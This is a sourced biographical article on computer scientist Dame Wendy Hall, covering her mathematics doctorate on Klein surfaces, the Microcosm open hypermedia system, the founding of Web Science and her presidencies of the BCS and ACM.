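# Dame Wendy Hall: hypermedia, Web Science and AI policy

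## From pure mathematics to computer science, to 1989

Dame Wendy Hall (born 1952) is a British computer scientist who has spent most of her career at the University of Southampton, where she is Regius Professor of Computer Science. Her team there built Microcosm, an early system for linking documents, and she later co-founded Web Science, the study of how technology and its users together shape the Web. She is the only person to have been president of both the British Computer Society and the Association for Computing Machinery, according to BCS's *Dame Wendy Hall*. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Regius Professor of Computer Science at the University of Southampton* suggests that she is best known for co-chairing the British government's 2017 review of artificial intelligence (AI).

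The fullest account of Hall's early career is her own, in Archives of IT's *Dame Wendy Hall* (2018), the transcript of an oral-history interview she gave some thirty to forty years after the events. University records confirm her degrees and her post at Southampton, but her memory is the only source for several of the best stories.

Hall wanted to study medicine when she was at a girls' grammar school in Ealing, west London. She recalls the headmistress telling her that it was no career for women and steering her towards mathematics and physics. She graduated from Southampton in 1974 with a first-class BSc in mathematics. She had started applying for teacher training when one of her lecturers suggested a doctorate, which she had barely heard of. She finished the doctorate in August 1977.

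### The thesis

Her supervisor was the mathematician David Singerman. In *Automorphisms and Coverings of Klein Surfaces*, Hall (1977) studied the symmetries of a family of shapes that includes the Möbius strip, and how one such shape can lie over another.

In mathematics, a surface is anything that looks like a flat sheet from close enough, such as the skin of a ball or of a ring doughnut. A Riemann surface also has a consistent way of measuring angles and a consistent clockwise direction. A Möbius strip, made by giving a strip of paper a half-twist and joining the ends, cannot be a Riemann surface because a small clock face that slides once round it comes back as its own mirror image.

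Each patch of a Klein surface has a map into the plane of complex numbers. Where two patches overlap, the change from one map to the other must preserve angles but may reverse the direction of rotation, so the surface does not need a consistent clockwise direction. One-sided surfaces therefore qualify, and so do surfaces with edges. The name is easily confused with the Klein bottle, which is only one example of a Klein surface. *Doubles of Klein Surfaces* (Costa, Hall and Singerman, 2012) traces the term "Klein surface" to the last chapter of a book that Felix Klein published in 1882.

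An automorphism is a mapping of a surface onto itself that keeps all this structure intact. One example is sliding a Möbius strip along its own length. After one full circuit every point has crossed to the opposite side of the centre line, and after two it is back where it began.

A covering is one surface lying over another so that each point below has the same number of points above it. A coat of paint on a paper Möbius strip is an example, with two points of paint over each point of the paper, one on each face. If the paint stops at the thin edge of the paper, it forms an annulus, an ordinary two-sided band with two edges. If it continues over the edge, it forms a torus, the surface of a doughnut. The thesis includes both coverings. The torus counts as a "folded" covering because its two sheets meet along the strip's edge.

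The Möbius strip has a third double covering, the Klein bottle, which is made by gluing two Möbius strips together along their edges. Costa and colleagues open with a limerick about it. They also show that there are no others. A one-sided surface with g cross-caps (Möbius strips sewn into holes) and k edges has 2<sup>g+2k−1</sup> − 1 double coverings, provided k is at least one. For the Möbius strip, g and k are both 1, which gives three. To work out how many edges each covering has, they use a rule from Hall's thesis, which was then 35 years old.

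Hall treated a surface as a folded-up plane, usually the hyperbolic plane, in which the angles of a triangle add up to less than 180 degrees. She started with a repeating pattern on the plane and counted all the points that the pattern's symmetries carry into one another as a single point, which gives a Klein surface. A question about the surface then becomes a question about the group of symmetries, which is often easier to answer.

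One of her results combines the two subjects in the title, automorphisms and coverings. It concerns one-sided surfaces without edges that have g cross-caps, where g is at least 3, and how many times a single automorphism of such a surface can be repeated before every point first returns to its start. Each surface has a two-sided double covering, so a known limit for two-sided surfaces gives an upper bound of 2(2g − 1). Hall proved that no surface reaches this bound. The maximum is 2g if g is odd and 2(g − 1) if g is even.

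The proof compares areas. The whole surface has area 2π(g − 2), and an automorphism that takes n steps to come home divides it into n pieces of equal area, so the largest n goes with the smallest piece. In the case that decides the matter, the piece has area 2π(1 − 1/r − 1/s), where r and s are whole numbers and n is their least common multiple. Dividing one area by the other gives

n = (g − 2) / (1 − 1/r − 1/s).

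With five cross-caps, r = 2 and s = 5 give 3/0.3 = 10, which is 2g. For even g, the best choice is r = 2 and s = 2(g − 1).

### Punched cards and the Commodore PET

None of this needed a computer. Hall had encountered computing as an undergraduate, when David Barron, Southampton's first professor of computing, taught the mathematics students FORTRAN, a language for numerical work. She hated it. She told Archives of IT that a student asked to find the area of a triangle would feed in about twenty punched cards and learn a day later that a full stop was missing. She dropped the course when she found that it did not count towards the examinations. She had said the same in Times Higher Education's *Root maps to missing links* (1995), so at least her dislike is not a late embellishment.

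A shortage of jobs in mathematics pushed her towards computing. Universities were contracting in 1977, and she recalls hundreds of applicants for each lectureship. Durham University interviewed her for a one-year post teaching mathematics to engineers, but gave the job to a man. By her account, the head of the mathematics department then took her aside and told her that she was the best mathematician they had interviewed. He said the engineering professors had refused to have her because she was a woman and they doubted that she could control a class of male engineers.

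The story has only Hall's word behind it, and she is vague on some particulars, such as how many men sat on the panel. It does fit what she said much earlier. In 1995 she told Times Higher Education that being the only woman taking a mathematics PhD at Southampton had "made no difference", but she also spoke, without giving details, of "definite disadvantages" in the late 1970s and early 1980s. In the 2018 version Durham is the first time she noticed a problem, which would put it just after the doctorate. (She also corrected herself in 2018: there had been other women, from abroad, and she was the only British one.)

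A week later she got the same kind of job at Oxford Polytechnic, now Oxford Brookes University, which lasted a year. Her future husband was working in Southampton, so she looked for a job nearby and found one at La Sainte Union, a teacher-training college run by Catholic nuns. There she taught mathematics to future secondary-school teachers. She has said it was not really the job she wanted.

She changed her mind about computers at the college. Her head of department, Jack Thomas, bought a Commodore PET, one of the first personal computers, and asked her for a course in BASIC, a programming language for beginners. She took the machine home for a summer and taught herself. According to Times Higher Education, she first used it in 1978. The PET gave results immediately, without punched cards or a day's wait, and she began to see what it might do in a classroom.

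Hall planned the college's first computing courses with John Layman, who taught geography there. When the BBC Micro, a British machine with better graphics, arrived, they used it for simulations. In one, students ran a national electricity grid as power stations came on and off and cold weather made people turn up their heating. Layman and some paid programmers wrote the code. Hall says she has never really been a programmer, and describes her talent as thinking about what computers could do for people and leaving others to work out how.

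### City University and the lectureship

Hall was enthusiastic about computing but wanted a qualification in it, so she took a part-time MSc at City University in London, one day a week for two years, with the college's support. She describes the course fondly but critically in City, University of London's *Professor Dame Wendy Hall is the recipient of the 2023 STEM Alumni* (2023). It covered compilers, operating systems, networks and databases, which she needed. She also wanted to learn about personal computers, but the course emphasised mainframes and still included analog computing, which represents numbers by continuous quantities such as voltages. About 100 students began the course, and just over 50 remained after the first-year examinations.

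In the 2018 interview, Hall speaks as if she already held the MSc when she applied to Southampton. But in the account she gave City, University of London, she started in September 1980, finished the taught part and final examinations in September 1982, and completed her project only after moving to Southampton. City dates the degree to 1986. So Southampton appointed a mathematician with a doctorate, two years of computing courses and an unfinished MSc. Hall has said she had no real research record in computing at the time, and thinks the university trusted her PhD.

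Two changes in government policy helped. The government moved to require anyone who trained teachers to have a postgraduate teaching qualification, which Hall lacked. It also funded more computer science students, and in 1983 universities across the country were advertising for people to teach them. Hall recalls starting as a lecturer in January 1984. The University of Southampton's alumni profile *Wendy Hall* confirms the year and places her in a new computer science group. Computing was still part of the mathematics department, and she says her old professors expected her to come to her senses and return to mathematics.

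### Prolog, videodiscs and Logo

Hall spent much of her first four or five years learning how to teach undergraduates to program. She also taught the theory of computation, which suited her training, and supervised students working in Prolog. A Prolog program is a set of facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. Given that Ann is Beth's mother, that Beth is Carl's mother, and that a mother's mother is a grandmother, it can deduce that Ann is Carl's grandmother. Prolog probably appealed to Hall, who had disliked the fiddliness of FORTRAN, because the programmer doesn't have to write out the search.

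Hall's project at City, with a lecturer named Susan Jones, was on intelligent tutoring systems, programs meant to adapt their teaching to the individual student. She wrote it in Prolog, a common language for AI research in those years. The project gives some basis to her later remark to Archives of IT that she "actually did start in AI". The remark also has some hindsight in it, since she said she had only lately rediscovered this and was speaking a year after the government published her AI review.

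Hall's other interest was teaching, and it soon took over. Laser videodiscs held film and still pictures, and a computer could jump straight to any part of a disc. When Hall saw interactive video on a computer screen, she immediately thought of education. She began with a disc from the University of London on the anatomy of the knee, and worked with Southampton's anatomists to design lessons around it. Projects on cell biology and history followed. Somebody had to write the code that put the video on the screen, and in 1995 she remembered the technology as unreliable and hard to move.

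She was also travelling to conferences at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where she became interested in the work of Seymour Papert, whom Brand called a "benevolent influence on computers in education" in *The Media Lab*. Children learn geometry with Papert's language, Logo, by instructing a "turtle" to move around the floor or the screen. To draw a square, a child has to work out that the turtle must go forward and turn through a right angle four times. If the angle is wrong, the child immediately sees the wrong shape. Hall read Papert's book *Mindstorms* and counts it among the things that made her want to teach with computers.

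### Hypertext, and a warning

At MIT, Hall also met people working on hypermedia, and through them she learned about the ideas of Ted Nelson and Douglas Engelbart. Hypertext is text in which readers can follow links from one passage to another. Hypermedia extends this to images, sound, video and other kinds of data. Nelson coined both words. Engelbart had built a working system, which he demonstrated live over a network in San Francisco in December 1968, using a mouse. Computer scientists now call this demonstration the "Mother of All Demos".

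Links had a practical appeal for someone with a shelf of videodiscs. A disc could hold every picture of the knee that a student might want, and a link could take the student from a sentence about a ligament to the right picture. Hall first came across Nelson as a speaker at a conference, and she cannot remember when she met Engelbart, so their ideas probably reached her before she knew either of them well. She later became friends with both men.

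Hall recalls a professor at Southampton, whom she does not name, telling her that multimedia and hypermedia were not computer science, and that if she carried on with them there would be no place for her at Southampton or in the field. Hers is again the only account, but the attitude is plausible for the time. The computer science she had learned at City centred on languages, compilers and operating systems, and a lecturer who made teaching materials with the anatomy department could easily seem to be doing educational technology instead.

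David Barron, the head of department, who had earlier failed to interest her in FORTRAN, took her side and backed her request for a sabbatical. She spent six months of 1989 at the University of Michigan, partly because her husband's employer had a sister company at Troy, outside Detroit. The visit helped her work because people at Michigan were already using videodiscs in education, and nobody there questioned whether they should. She has said this gave her "permission in my head" to do this type of research.

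When she returned from Michigan, she was promoted to senior lecturer and felt that her department now accepted what she was doing. She still had to finish designing Microcosm, a hypermedia system of her own that she had begun to plan before she left.

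## Microcosm and the arrival of the World Wide Web, 1989 to 2001

The University of Southampton's library holds the papers of Lord Mountbatten, the last Viceroy of India. The university puts the collection at about 250,000 papers and 50,000 photographs, plus film and sound recordings. Historians there wanted to link this material on a computer so that a reader could go from a letter to a photograph of the meeting it mentions. In *Microcosm* (1990), Fountain, Hall and colleagues described a prototype covering 1947 and 1948, with the letters in text files on a hard disk and the photographs on a videodisc. A user might later want to add a spreadsheet or an essay written in Word.

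Many hypertext programs of the time stored a link inside the document, as a marker where the reader would click. But nobody can add a marker to a finished videodisc or CD-ROM, and a marker inside a spreadsheet file may stop the spreadsheet program from reading the file. *Vision and Reality of Hypertext and Graphical User Interfaces* reprints a passage in which Hall recalls that she therefore thought of links "as being separate entities that you could apply".

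Computer scientists call this design open hypermedia. It stores links separately from documents, so that the links can work on files made in any program. Southampton did not invent it. Intermedia, a system from Brown University, already kept its links separate, and in 1989 Sun Microsystems released a link service that other programs could use, but only if their developers had modified them for it. Hall's team wanted links that would work with unmodified programs.

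### Who built it, and when

Hugh Davis, one of the original designers, gives the best account of the work in his doctoral thesis, *Data Integrity Problems in an Open Hypermedia Link Service* (1995). He says it began when a third-year student supervised by Andrew Fountain wrote a program for annotating text on a CD-ROM. The group called the program Microcosm because it was a small part of the system they had in mind, and they never thought of a better name. Ian Heath and Davis then built larger prototypes in different programming languages, and the group used what it had learned from all three programs to specify Microcosm 1.0.

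Gary Hill later worked on the message system and on running Microcosm across several computers, and Les Carr worked on bringing its links to the Web. Davis managed the laboratory. He thanks Hall for academic direction and for raising the money, which fits her description of herself as someone who leaves the programming to others.

Sources disagree about when work on Microcosm began. Davis writes that a small group met to discuss the problem in 1988, while Davis, Hall and colleagues (1992), in *MICROCOSM*, say that they had been working on the model since 1989. Both dates are probably right, 1988 for the first discussions and 1989 for the main development. Some accounts give 1984, the year Hall joined the department, but the team's papers do not support that date. The first full version was ready in January 1990.

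Hall told Archives of IT that the BBC documentary *Hyperland* had inspired Microcosm's design. In the film, the writer Douglas Adams falls asleep in front of his television and dreams of a software agent that guides him through linked text and video. However, the BBC produced the film in 1990, and Hall says in the same interview that her team was demonstrating Microcosm at the end of 1989. Unless she saw some of the film early, it cannot have inspired the first design, though it may have influenced later versions.

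### How a link worked

Davis explains the mechanism through the example of someone who is reading a text about Alice on screen and wants to know more about the word "kings".

1. The reader selects "kings" and chooses "Follow Link" from a menu. The program showing the text, which the team called a viewer, sends Microcosm a message containing the word, the requested action, the document's identity and, if possible, the word's position.
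2. Microcosm passes the message along a chain of small programs called filters. Each filter can ignore the message, change it, block it or add a message of its own.
3. Some of the filters are linkbases, Microcosm's databases of links. A linkbase searches its records for "kings" and adds a message for each link that applies.
4. At the end of the chain, the link dispatcher collects these messages and shows the reader a list of destinations.
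5. The reader picks one. Microcosm finds the file and opens it in a suitable program.

The linkbase in the example has three links that apply, one of each type:

| Type of link | Where it works | Destination for "kings" |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | Wherever the word occurs, in any document | The House of Windsor |
| Local | Wherever the word occurs in one document | A list of English kings and queens |
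| Specific | At one position in one document | A picture of Alice on a chessboard |

Several linkbases could be in the chain at once, commonly three: one from the original author, one leading to glossaries and background material, and one for the reader's private links. A lecturer and a student could therefore have different links on the same text without changing it.

The generic link saved the most work. Suppose the phrase "Viceroy's House" occurs once in each of 500 documents, and an editor wants every occurrence to lead to the same photograph. With embedded links, she has to insert 500 markers and change them all if she later finds a better photograph. With a generic link, she creates a single record and edits only that record to change the photograph. If a colleague later adds another document containing the phrase, the link works there immediately.

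However, a generic link matches words regardless of their meaning. The one in Davis's example would offer the House of Windsor to someone reading about chess. An author could avoid this by using local links, but would then have to make one for each document.

Hall has said that a linkbase also recorded the reason for each link, and she now sees this as an early version of the Semantic Web, Berners-Lee's later plan for data that machines can process. Evans, in *The Woman Who Linked The Web In A 'Microcosm'*, similarly describes Hall as interested in how ideas connect and why. The typical record that Davis prints, however, has a description of the link's destination, "Basic Ciliary Structure and Function", but no entry for why someone made the link.

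### Programs that knew nothing of Microcosm

The team wrote its own viewers for text, pictures, sound and video. It could also adapt programs such as Word, often with a few lines of code that added a Microcosm menu. In programs that allowed no changes, the reader copied a word to the clipboard and then chose "Follow Link" from Microcosm's icon. Microcosm took the word from the clipboard and wrote the message itself.

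The clipboard held the word but not its exact position in the document, so specific links were impossible. Local and generic links still worked.

Readers also had trouble seeing which words had links. Microcosm's own viewers could highlight some specific links as buttons, but comparing every word on the screen with every generic link took too long. Davis and colleagues looked at the links that authors had made and found that about 70% started from one or two complete words, or about 90% when they excluded links already shown as buttons. So they added a "Show Links" command, which split a selected passage into single words and pairs of words and looked up each of them. It would have missed most of the remaining 10%, and readers still had to think of using it.

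### Edited and moved files

Keeping links apart from documents created a problem that embedded links largely avoid. One of Davis's examples is a specific link on the phrase "Ciliary movement", which starts 436 characters into a file. If somebody inserts a ten-character word near the top, the phrase moves to position 446, but the linkbase still has 436, so the link points to the wrong place. An embedded marker would have moved with the text. Generic links also survive such edits because they do not depend on position.

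One repair was to store the phrase's distance from the end of the file as well. If the file had 1,000 characters, the phrase started 564 characters from the end. After the insertion the file has 1,010 characters, and counting back 564 gives the correct position, 446. This fails if someone has edited the text on both sides of the phrase, and the software then has to search for the words themselves. Davis thought that such methods could repair nearly all broken links but could not guarantee to repair every one. He concluded that a completely reliable system would have to be less open, for example by requiring people to edit documents only with programs that also updated the links.

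Moving files could also break links. Microcosm gave each document an identifier and kept a list of file locations, so a user could safely move a file by updating the list. If the user moved or deleted a file without updating the list, links to it stopped working.

To assess how much this mattered, Davis examined 8,042 links in demonstration applications at Southampton. In the tutorials, 48% of links were generic or local, so about half were specific links and at risk from editing. But Microcosm had been in use for over a year before anyone complained, because most of its documents were finished teaching materials or archives that few people edited. The problem became pressing when a major user started on a second edition.

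In a study of how people used the system, Davis and colleagues report that readers still relied heavily on the ordinary file directories, even when documents had many links and buttons. This was an awkward finding for a project about links, and the team responded by building a better file browser, with descriptions and keywords.

Hall, Davis and Gerard Hutchings brought the work together in a 1996 book, *Rethinking Hypermedia*. Peter Brown of the University of Kent, whose research led to Guide, a rival system, reviewed it for Times Higher Education in *Links forged to break old chains* (1997). He admired the idea of links between concepts and called the team visionaries in that respect. But he found the book's "steady hard sell" tedious and wanted a chapter measuring Microcosm's advantages and disadvantages in real applications.

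The criticism is fair. The team had published some numbers, including the 70% figure and Davis's count, but these describe the links that authors made, and readers cannot tell from them whether a historian or a student found more with Microcosm than without it.

### Meeting the Web

Hall met Tim Berners-Lee at the first European hypertext conference, where her team presented Microcosm and he talked about the project that became the World Wide Web. He was working at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The conference was almost certainly in November 1990, although Hall remembers it as December. The university's record of the paper by Fountain and colleagues gives November, as does *The Evolution of Hypertext Link Services* (Carr, Hall and De Roure, 1999), which places the conference in Versailles.

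Microcosm was further along at that point. A Web browser and a server first communicated over the internet in December 1990, according to a timeline from W3C (2005), the Web's standards body. A year later, the organisers of a hypertext conference in Texas accepted Berners-Lee's paper on the Web only as a poster.

The Web's links looked primitive to hypertext researchers. A Web page contains its own links, each with the address of one destination. *The Microcosm Link Service and its Application to the World Wide Web*, which Carr, Hall and colleagues presented at the first World Wide Web conference in May 1994, described three weaknesses in this design.

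When a link is part of a Web page, nobody can change it without revising the page, a problem called link fossilisation. With Microcosm, an author could change a text's links, or replace the whole set, without changing the text.

Web links decay because each one contains the name of a particular machine and the location of a file on it. If the owner moves the file, every link to it breaks, and the owner cannot know who made those links. Carr and colleagues claimed only that Microcosm's links did not decay "as often!", and the trouble with moved files justified their caution.

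When a Web link opened a file in another program, such as a word processor, the reader reached a dead end, unable to follow Web links any further. Microcosm could let the reader continue following links from that program, through the clipboard if necessary.

These were real faults, and Web users still encounter broken links. But the comparison left out the advantage that embedded links have when people edit their text. Carr and colleagues also acknowledged that they had built Microcosm for a personal workstation and that it could not handle documents spread over a network, which the Web did from the start.

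### Adding Microcosm's links to the Web

In 1995 Hall told Times Higher Education that "the Web is a pain", because it was chaotic and things were hard to find. She also said Berners-Lee had created a wonderful tool. By then her group was trying to add what she thought the Web lacked.

In *Linking the World Wide Web and Microcosm*, Hall, Carr and De Roure describe three ways of linking the two systems. Microcosm could treat a Web browser as one more viewer. An author could also write in Microcosm and convert the result into ordinary Web pages, which kept the links but lost most of their flexibility. The third and most ambitious way, which became the Distributed Link Service, was to put linkbases on Web servers so that people without Microcosm could use its links.

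A reader using the service could select any words on a Web page and choose "Follow Link" from a small additional program. The program sent the words to a server, which looked them up in its linkbases and returned a page titled "Available Links". The server could also insert links from its linkbases into a page before sending it, so two readers could in principle receive the same page with different links.

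The drawback was that readers had to download and install an additional program before they could select words and ask for links. Inserting the links at the server avoided this, but readers could then click only on the links the server had provided.

By 1999 the service was also analysing pages for key phrases, people's names and bibliographic citations that it could turn into links. Carr and colleagues discuss XLink, a proposed Web standard that would let people keep databases of links separate from documents. The idea of separate links had reached the Web's standards process, but XLink tied each link to particular places in particular documents and had no equivalent of the generic link.

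### The company and the professorship

Davis oversaw the first public release, Microcosm 2.0, in 1992. Two large projects in a national programme for university teaching used the system to deliver their materials. A team of professional programmers under Hutchings produced version 3.0, the first commercial version, in 1994. The group formed Multicosm Ltd to sell the technology. The company took over the programmers in 1995 and was about to release version 3.2 that November. Hall's commercial research at the time included configuring a Microcosm system for the retailer Marks and Spencer.

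Hall says the team patented the linkbase, "Not that it gave us any money". She gives no date or details of the patent, and her remark about money refers only to the patent, not to the company.

The research did much more for her career. In 1994 Southampton made her a professor, the first female engineering professor there, according to the Centre for Computing History's profile *Wendy Hall*. She remembers being "both proud and a bit intimidated". She was usually the only woman at committee meetings, although people showed her rather more respect once she had the title. By late 1995 her research group had grown from three academics and a doctoral student to around 30 people, and about three quarters of its work was on Microcosm.

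The vice-chancellor, Howard Newby, then gave her a year's research fellowship. She used the time to apply for a five-year fellowship from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, and won it. She planned to make Microcosm more intelligent, but the Web was growing so fast that the group had to develop a Web version and became a Web research group as well.

### Why the Web spread and Microcosm did not

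Hall attributes the Web's success to Berners-Lee making it open and free for everyone, whereas Microcosm was proprietary. She still considers Microcosm the much more sophisticated system. In 1995 she had called the Web closed, meaning that its links were hidden inside documents. In 2018 she called Microcosm "closed" by comparison with the Web, meaning that a company owned it, which turned out to matter more than where the links were kept.

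Robert Cailliau, who worked with Berners-Lee on the Web, partly agrees with Hall, though neither is a neutral witness. In *how the WWW came about* (Europhysics News, 2013), he mentions the Web's free standards and early release into the public domain. But he also says the Web used the internet's existing system of names, and its hypertext was simple enough to grow indefinitely.

Davis, who had spent years on Microcosm, wrote in 1995 that the Web had succeeded because it was readily available, simple and almost invisible in its use of the network. He noted that people mostly used it to look through files on distant computers, and cared less about following links within the text. He admitted that most users had wanted easy access to information on the internet, whereas researchers had expected progress to come from more sophisticated systems.

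This suggests that Hall's explanation is correct but incomplete. A free Microcosm would probably have found more users, but it would still have been a system for one computer or a local network when the Web was taking off. It would also have been hard to extend worldwide. Davis thought the editing problem was probably the main obstacle, because people everywhere would be changing documents without updating the linkbases that pointed into them. The Web had a version of this problem, but its design allowed links to break. Anyone could link to a page without asking its owner, and if the page later disappeared, the reader got an error message and the rest of the Web kept working.

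## Founding Web Science and leading the computing profession

In 1996 Hall began a five-year fellowship funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). The following year the EPSRC's chief executive, Richard Brook, invited her to join its own council, which decided its research policy. She served until 2002, and told Archives of IT that the role was "the beginning of my policy work" and that she was quite young to be doing it.

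With the fellowship paying for her time, Southampton created new posts and brought in two specialists in AI, Nick Jennings and Nigel Shadbolt. Together they formed the Intelligence, Agents, Multimedia Research Group. (Agents are programs that act on a user's behalf.)

According to her University of Southampton profile, Hall served on the Prime Minister's Council for Science and Technology for six years from 2004. She was also a founder member of the Scientific Council of the European Research Council.

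In 2002 Hall became head of Electronics and Computer Science at Southampton. She had also agreed to be president of the British Computer Society (BCS) in 2003–04, expecting a quiet year beforehand to settle into the headship. But the vice-chancellor, Bill Wakeham, reorganised the university, and she had to turn her department into a school with different governance rules while she was president. She went ahead with both because she thought the BCS might not ask her again.

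A fire destroyed two of the school's buildings, probably in 2005. Hall gives no date, but says that the recovery took up the last two years of her headship, which ended in 2007. The fire started overnight, probably with an electrical spark from something overheating in a laboratory, and nobody was inside. Hall was at a meeting in New York and heard about it by phone on a Sunday morning. The school had to keep teaching and doing research without the two buildings.

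### Help for the Semantic Web

Hall had been meeting Tim Berners-Lee at conferences since 1990. After dinner at a 2004 conference in New York, he told her he was struggling to interest people in the Semantic Web. He was based at MIT and wanted a European partner to help him build it.

The Semantic Web would link data for programs to process, much as the Web links documents for people to read. *A Framework for Web Science* (Berners-Lee, Hall and colleagues, 2006) explains the idea with a table in which each row is a car and each column is a property such as its colour or owner. A person can see what the heading "owner" means, but a program can't. On the Semantic Web, the car and the relation of ownership would each have an identifier of the same kind as a Web address, and a program could look up what the identifier stood for.

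The benefit comes from combining tables. Suppose a licensing office publishes a table of who owns each car, and a manufacturer publishes a list of cars with faulty brakes. If both use the same identifiers for cars, a program can work out which owners to warn, which neither table shows alone. An ordinary search engine would find documents about faulty brakes, but the reader would have to identify the owners.

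Hall came to see her linkbases as a forerunner of this plan. She says she and Berners-Lee used to discuss their ideas without realising how much they had in common.

The difficulty was that the people who held the data had to publish them, and the first to do so would gain little until others joined in. Berners-Lee and colleagues admit that many would at first be worse off. The tools an organisation has built up to handle its data may no longer work once the data are on the Web, and in 2006 replacements were not yet on the market.

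Hall and Shadbolt flew to Boston to discuss the problem with Berners-Lee and his colleague Daniel Weitzner, a lawyer. They asked what would make people take up the Semantic Web, which led them to ask how the original Web had grown. By Hall's account, they realised that technology alone could not explain this growth. The Web had grown because millions of people had decided to publish pages and link to other people's, and they would need sociology, economics and law as well as computing to understand why. So they decided, "rather naively" as she puts it, to start a new discipline.

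### The argument for a science of the Web

After a workshop in London in September 2005, the group published two founding texts in 2006. "Creating a Science of the Web" appeared in the journal *Science*, and the Web Science Trust's *A celebration of 10 Years of the Science of the Web* (2016) dates the discipline from it. The four from the Boston meeting wrote the paper with James Hendler, an American computer scientist. Kieron O'Hara, also at Southampton, joined the five of them for the 130-page *A Framework for Web Science*.

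Both texts start from a difference between physics and computer science. Physicists look for the laws behind something that already exists, whereas computer scientists mostly build new things. Studying and building the Web involves both kinds of work. Engineers designed its languages and protocols, but patterns that nobody had planned appeared when millions of people began to use them. These patterns depend on how people behave, which depends on law and custom. For Berners-Lee and colleagues, the key question is how to design a system that works well when nobody is in charge of it.

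They also wanted Web Science to meet the usual standards of science, with hypotheses that evidence could prove wrong and studies that others could repeat. This is difficult to do. For example, one survey apparently found that 27% of pages with German addresses changed every week, compared with 3% of pages on the Web as a whole. But more than a million of the German addresses led to a single pornography site that a program constantly rewrote.

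*Web Science*, a follow-up that Hall co-wrote with Hendler, Shadbolt and others, gives a good example of a question that needs both computing and social science: why did Wikipedia succeed? It runs on MediaWiki, a free program that anyone can use to set up a similar site. Many people have done so, but many of their sites have attracted few users. The software cannot account for the difference, because all these sites use it.

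Mathematics doesn't settle the question either. Hendler and colleagues show that a few types of link in Wikipedia are very common and most are rare, a pattern similar to the one earlier researchers had found across the Web. But a site could have this pattern and still fail. To explain Wikipedia's success, a researcher has to study how its contributors organise themselves, what its readers want, and how its software lets people create articles, edit them and track other people's changes. Hendler and colleagues call such a combination of technology, rules and people a "social machine", a term from a book that Berners-Lee co-wrote in 1999.

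A system's success can also create problems that do not appear in a small trial and are hard to predict from one. Mosaic, an early Web browser, had over a million downloads in its first year. The Web then grew so large that people needed search engines to find anything. Once search engines were popular, website owners learned to trick them into ranking their pages higher, and engineers had to improve the engines again.

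These examples are a strong argument for bringing the subjects together but a weaker one for founding a new discipline. Hendler and colleagues mention that researchers from several existing disciplines had already written dozens of papers about Wikipedia.

### The Initiative, the Trust and the Institute

MIT and Southampton launched the Web Science Research Initiative in November 2006 as a joint programme to hold workshops and pay for research fellowships. Its founders hoped other universities would follow, but they had not yet raised any outside money. Lohr (2006), in *Group of University Researchers to Make Web Science a Field of Study*, quotes Hall as wanting "undergraduate and graduate programs in Web science" eventually.

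The University of Southampton won funding for a doctoral training centre in Web Science, which Hall directed and which involved departments from law to health sciences. A later grant was to pay for training 65 more doctoral students over five years. The university also started an undergraduate degree in the subject and a free online course. The first Web Science conference took place in Athens in 2009, and the 2011 conference in Koblenz attracted 198 submissions from 30 countries.

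In November 2009 the founders set up the Web Science Trust to take over from the Initiative. It gained charitable status early the next year, which allowed it to raise its own funds, according to the University of Southampton's *Web Science 'comes of age'* (2010). The Trust supports the annual conference and a worldwide network of laboratories. It has also led a project to build "Web observatories", shared collections of data about the Web with tools for analysing them.

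Noshir Contractor of Northwestern University became executive director of the Web Science Trust in May 2024, though some profiles still list Hall in that post. She remains one of the Trust's directors and trustees.

Her main post in Web Science is now director of the Web Science Institute, which Southampton opened in about 2014. The Institute is the university's own research centre, unlike the Trust, which is an international charity that the university hosts. The Institute funds pilot projects, brings together researchers from different faculties and publishes papers on AI policy and other subjects.

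AI has become a large part of the Web Science Institute's work. The *WSI Annual Report 2025* (2025), subtitled "Reimagining AI for a better world", describes a new university-wide AI programme that the Institute leads, and an online master's degree in AI that 40 people had signed up for before the first course. In 2018, Hall told Archives of IT that she expected to apply the methods of Web Science to AI.

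### Whether Web Science is a discipline

The founders faced this question in public within a year of the launch, at a panel at the World Wide Web conference in May 2007. Windley (2007) recorded the discussion in *Web Science: Do We Need a New Discipline?*

Peter Patel-Schneider of Bell Labs argued that computing researchers do not form a discipline just because they all study the Web. He also worried that a separate field would lose touch with the people it most needed. Weitzner replied that the Web was worth studying in its own right, since some security methods that worked on other computer systems had failed there. Shadbolt said naming the field could bring order to work that had lacked it.

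The moderator then asked for an example of a claim in Web Science that evidence could prove false. Weitzner offered "P3P will solve the privacy problem". P3P was a standard that let websites describe their privacy policies in a form browsers could read, and he knew its problems well. The answer was partly a joke, and it did little to help his case, because a lawyer or a computer scientist could have tested the claim without a new discipline.

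Later in the discussion, Weitzner also conceded that Web Science was not a discipline in the sense of having its own way of doing law, for example, but said it could still be a new field. This seems right, and it grants much of what Patel-Schneider wanted. Windley came away sympathetic because researchers may all say they want to work across disciplines, but little happens until somebody provides money and organisation.

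Another doubt was about whose interests the new field would serve. *Web Science belated one-up-personship*, a message to the Association of Internet Researchers' mailing list, joked that the association had held a workshop on "Web Science" in 2004, before Berners-Lee's group took up the name. The serious complaint was that the Initiative wanted to use other disciplines for the goals of computer science, chiefly to build a better information system. Hall's account gives this some support, since the Boston talks began as a search for ways to promote the Semantic Web.

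The worry remained when Bernstein (2011), in *Web Science Curriculum*, reported from a workshop on what to teach. He found that computer science dominated and saw a clear fear that sociology and the other social sciences would be "read out of meeting", although the participants plainly wanted to include them.

Susan Halford, a sociologist who helped to direct the Institute at Southampton, argued in *Semantic web innovations are likely to have implications for us all* (LSE Impact of Social Sciences blog, 2014) that Web Science had to be a critical discipline. Social scientists would use their own theories to ask what sort of Web people were making, and would need more technical training to do it well. That is a larger role than studying users for engineers, but it depends on how much say social scientists have in each university.

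Hall defends Web Science but told Archives of IT that she hates both words in its name. She thinks "Web" makes people expect a study of technical standards, and "science" makes them expect something hard, when the founders meant knowledge in general. They could not use "network science" because other researchers were already using it. With hindsight, she might have chosen "connectivity science".

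### President of the BCS and the ACM

Hall rose through the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, from the 1990s. She chaired its publications board, joined its council and was a vice-president before becoming president. She remembers "a fabulous year" but says much more about the reorganisation at Southampton than about anything she changed at the BCS.

Her presidency of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) left clearer results. The ACM is an international society for computer scientists, with headquarters in New York. The chair of its publications board had noticed her work for the BCS and invited her to join. She moved on to the council and the vice-presidency, and the members elected her president in July 2008. She was the first president from outside North America. (She is careful to put it this way because a Canadian woman had held the post before her.)

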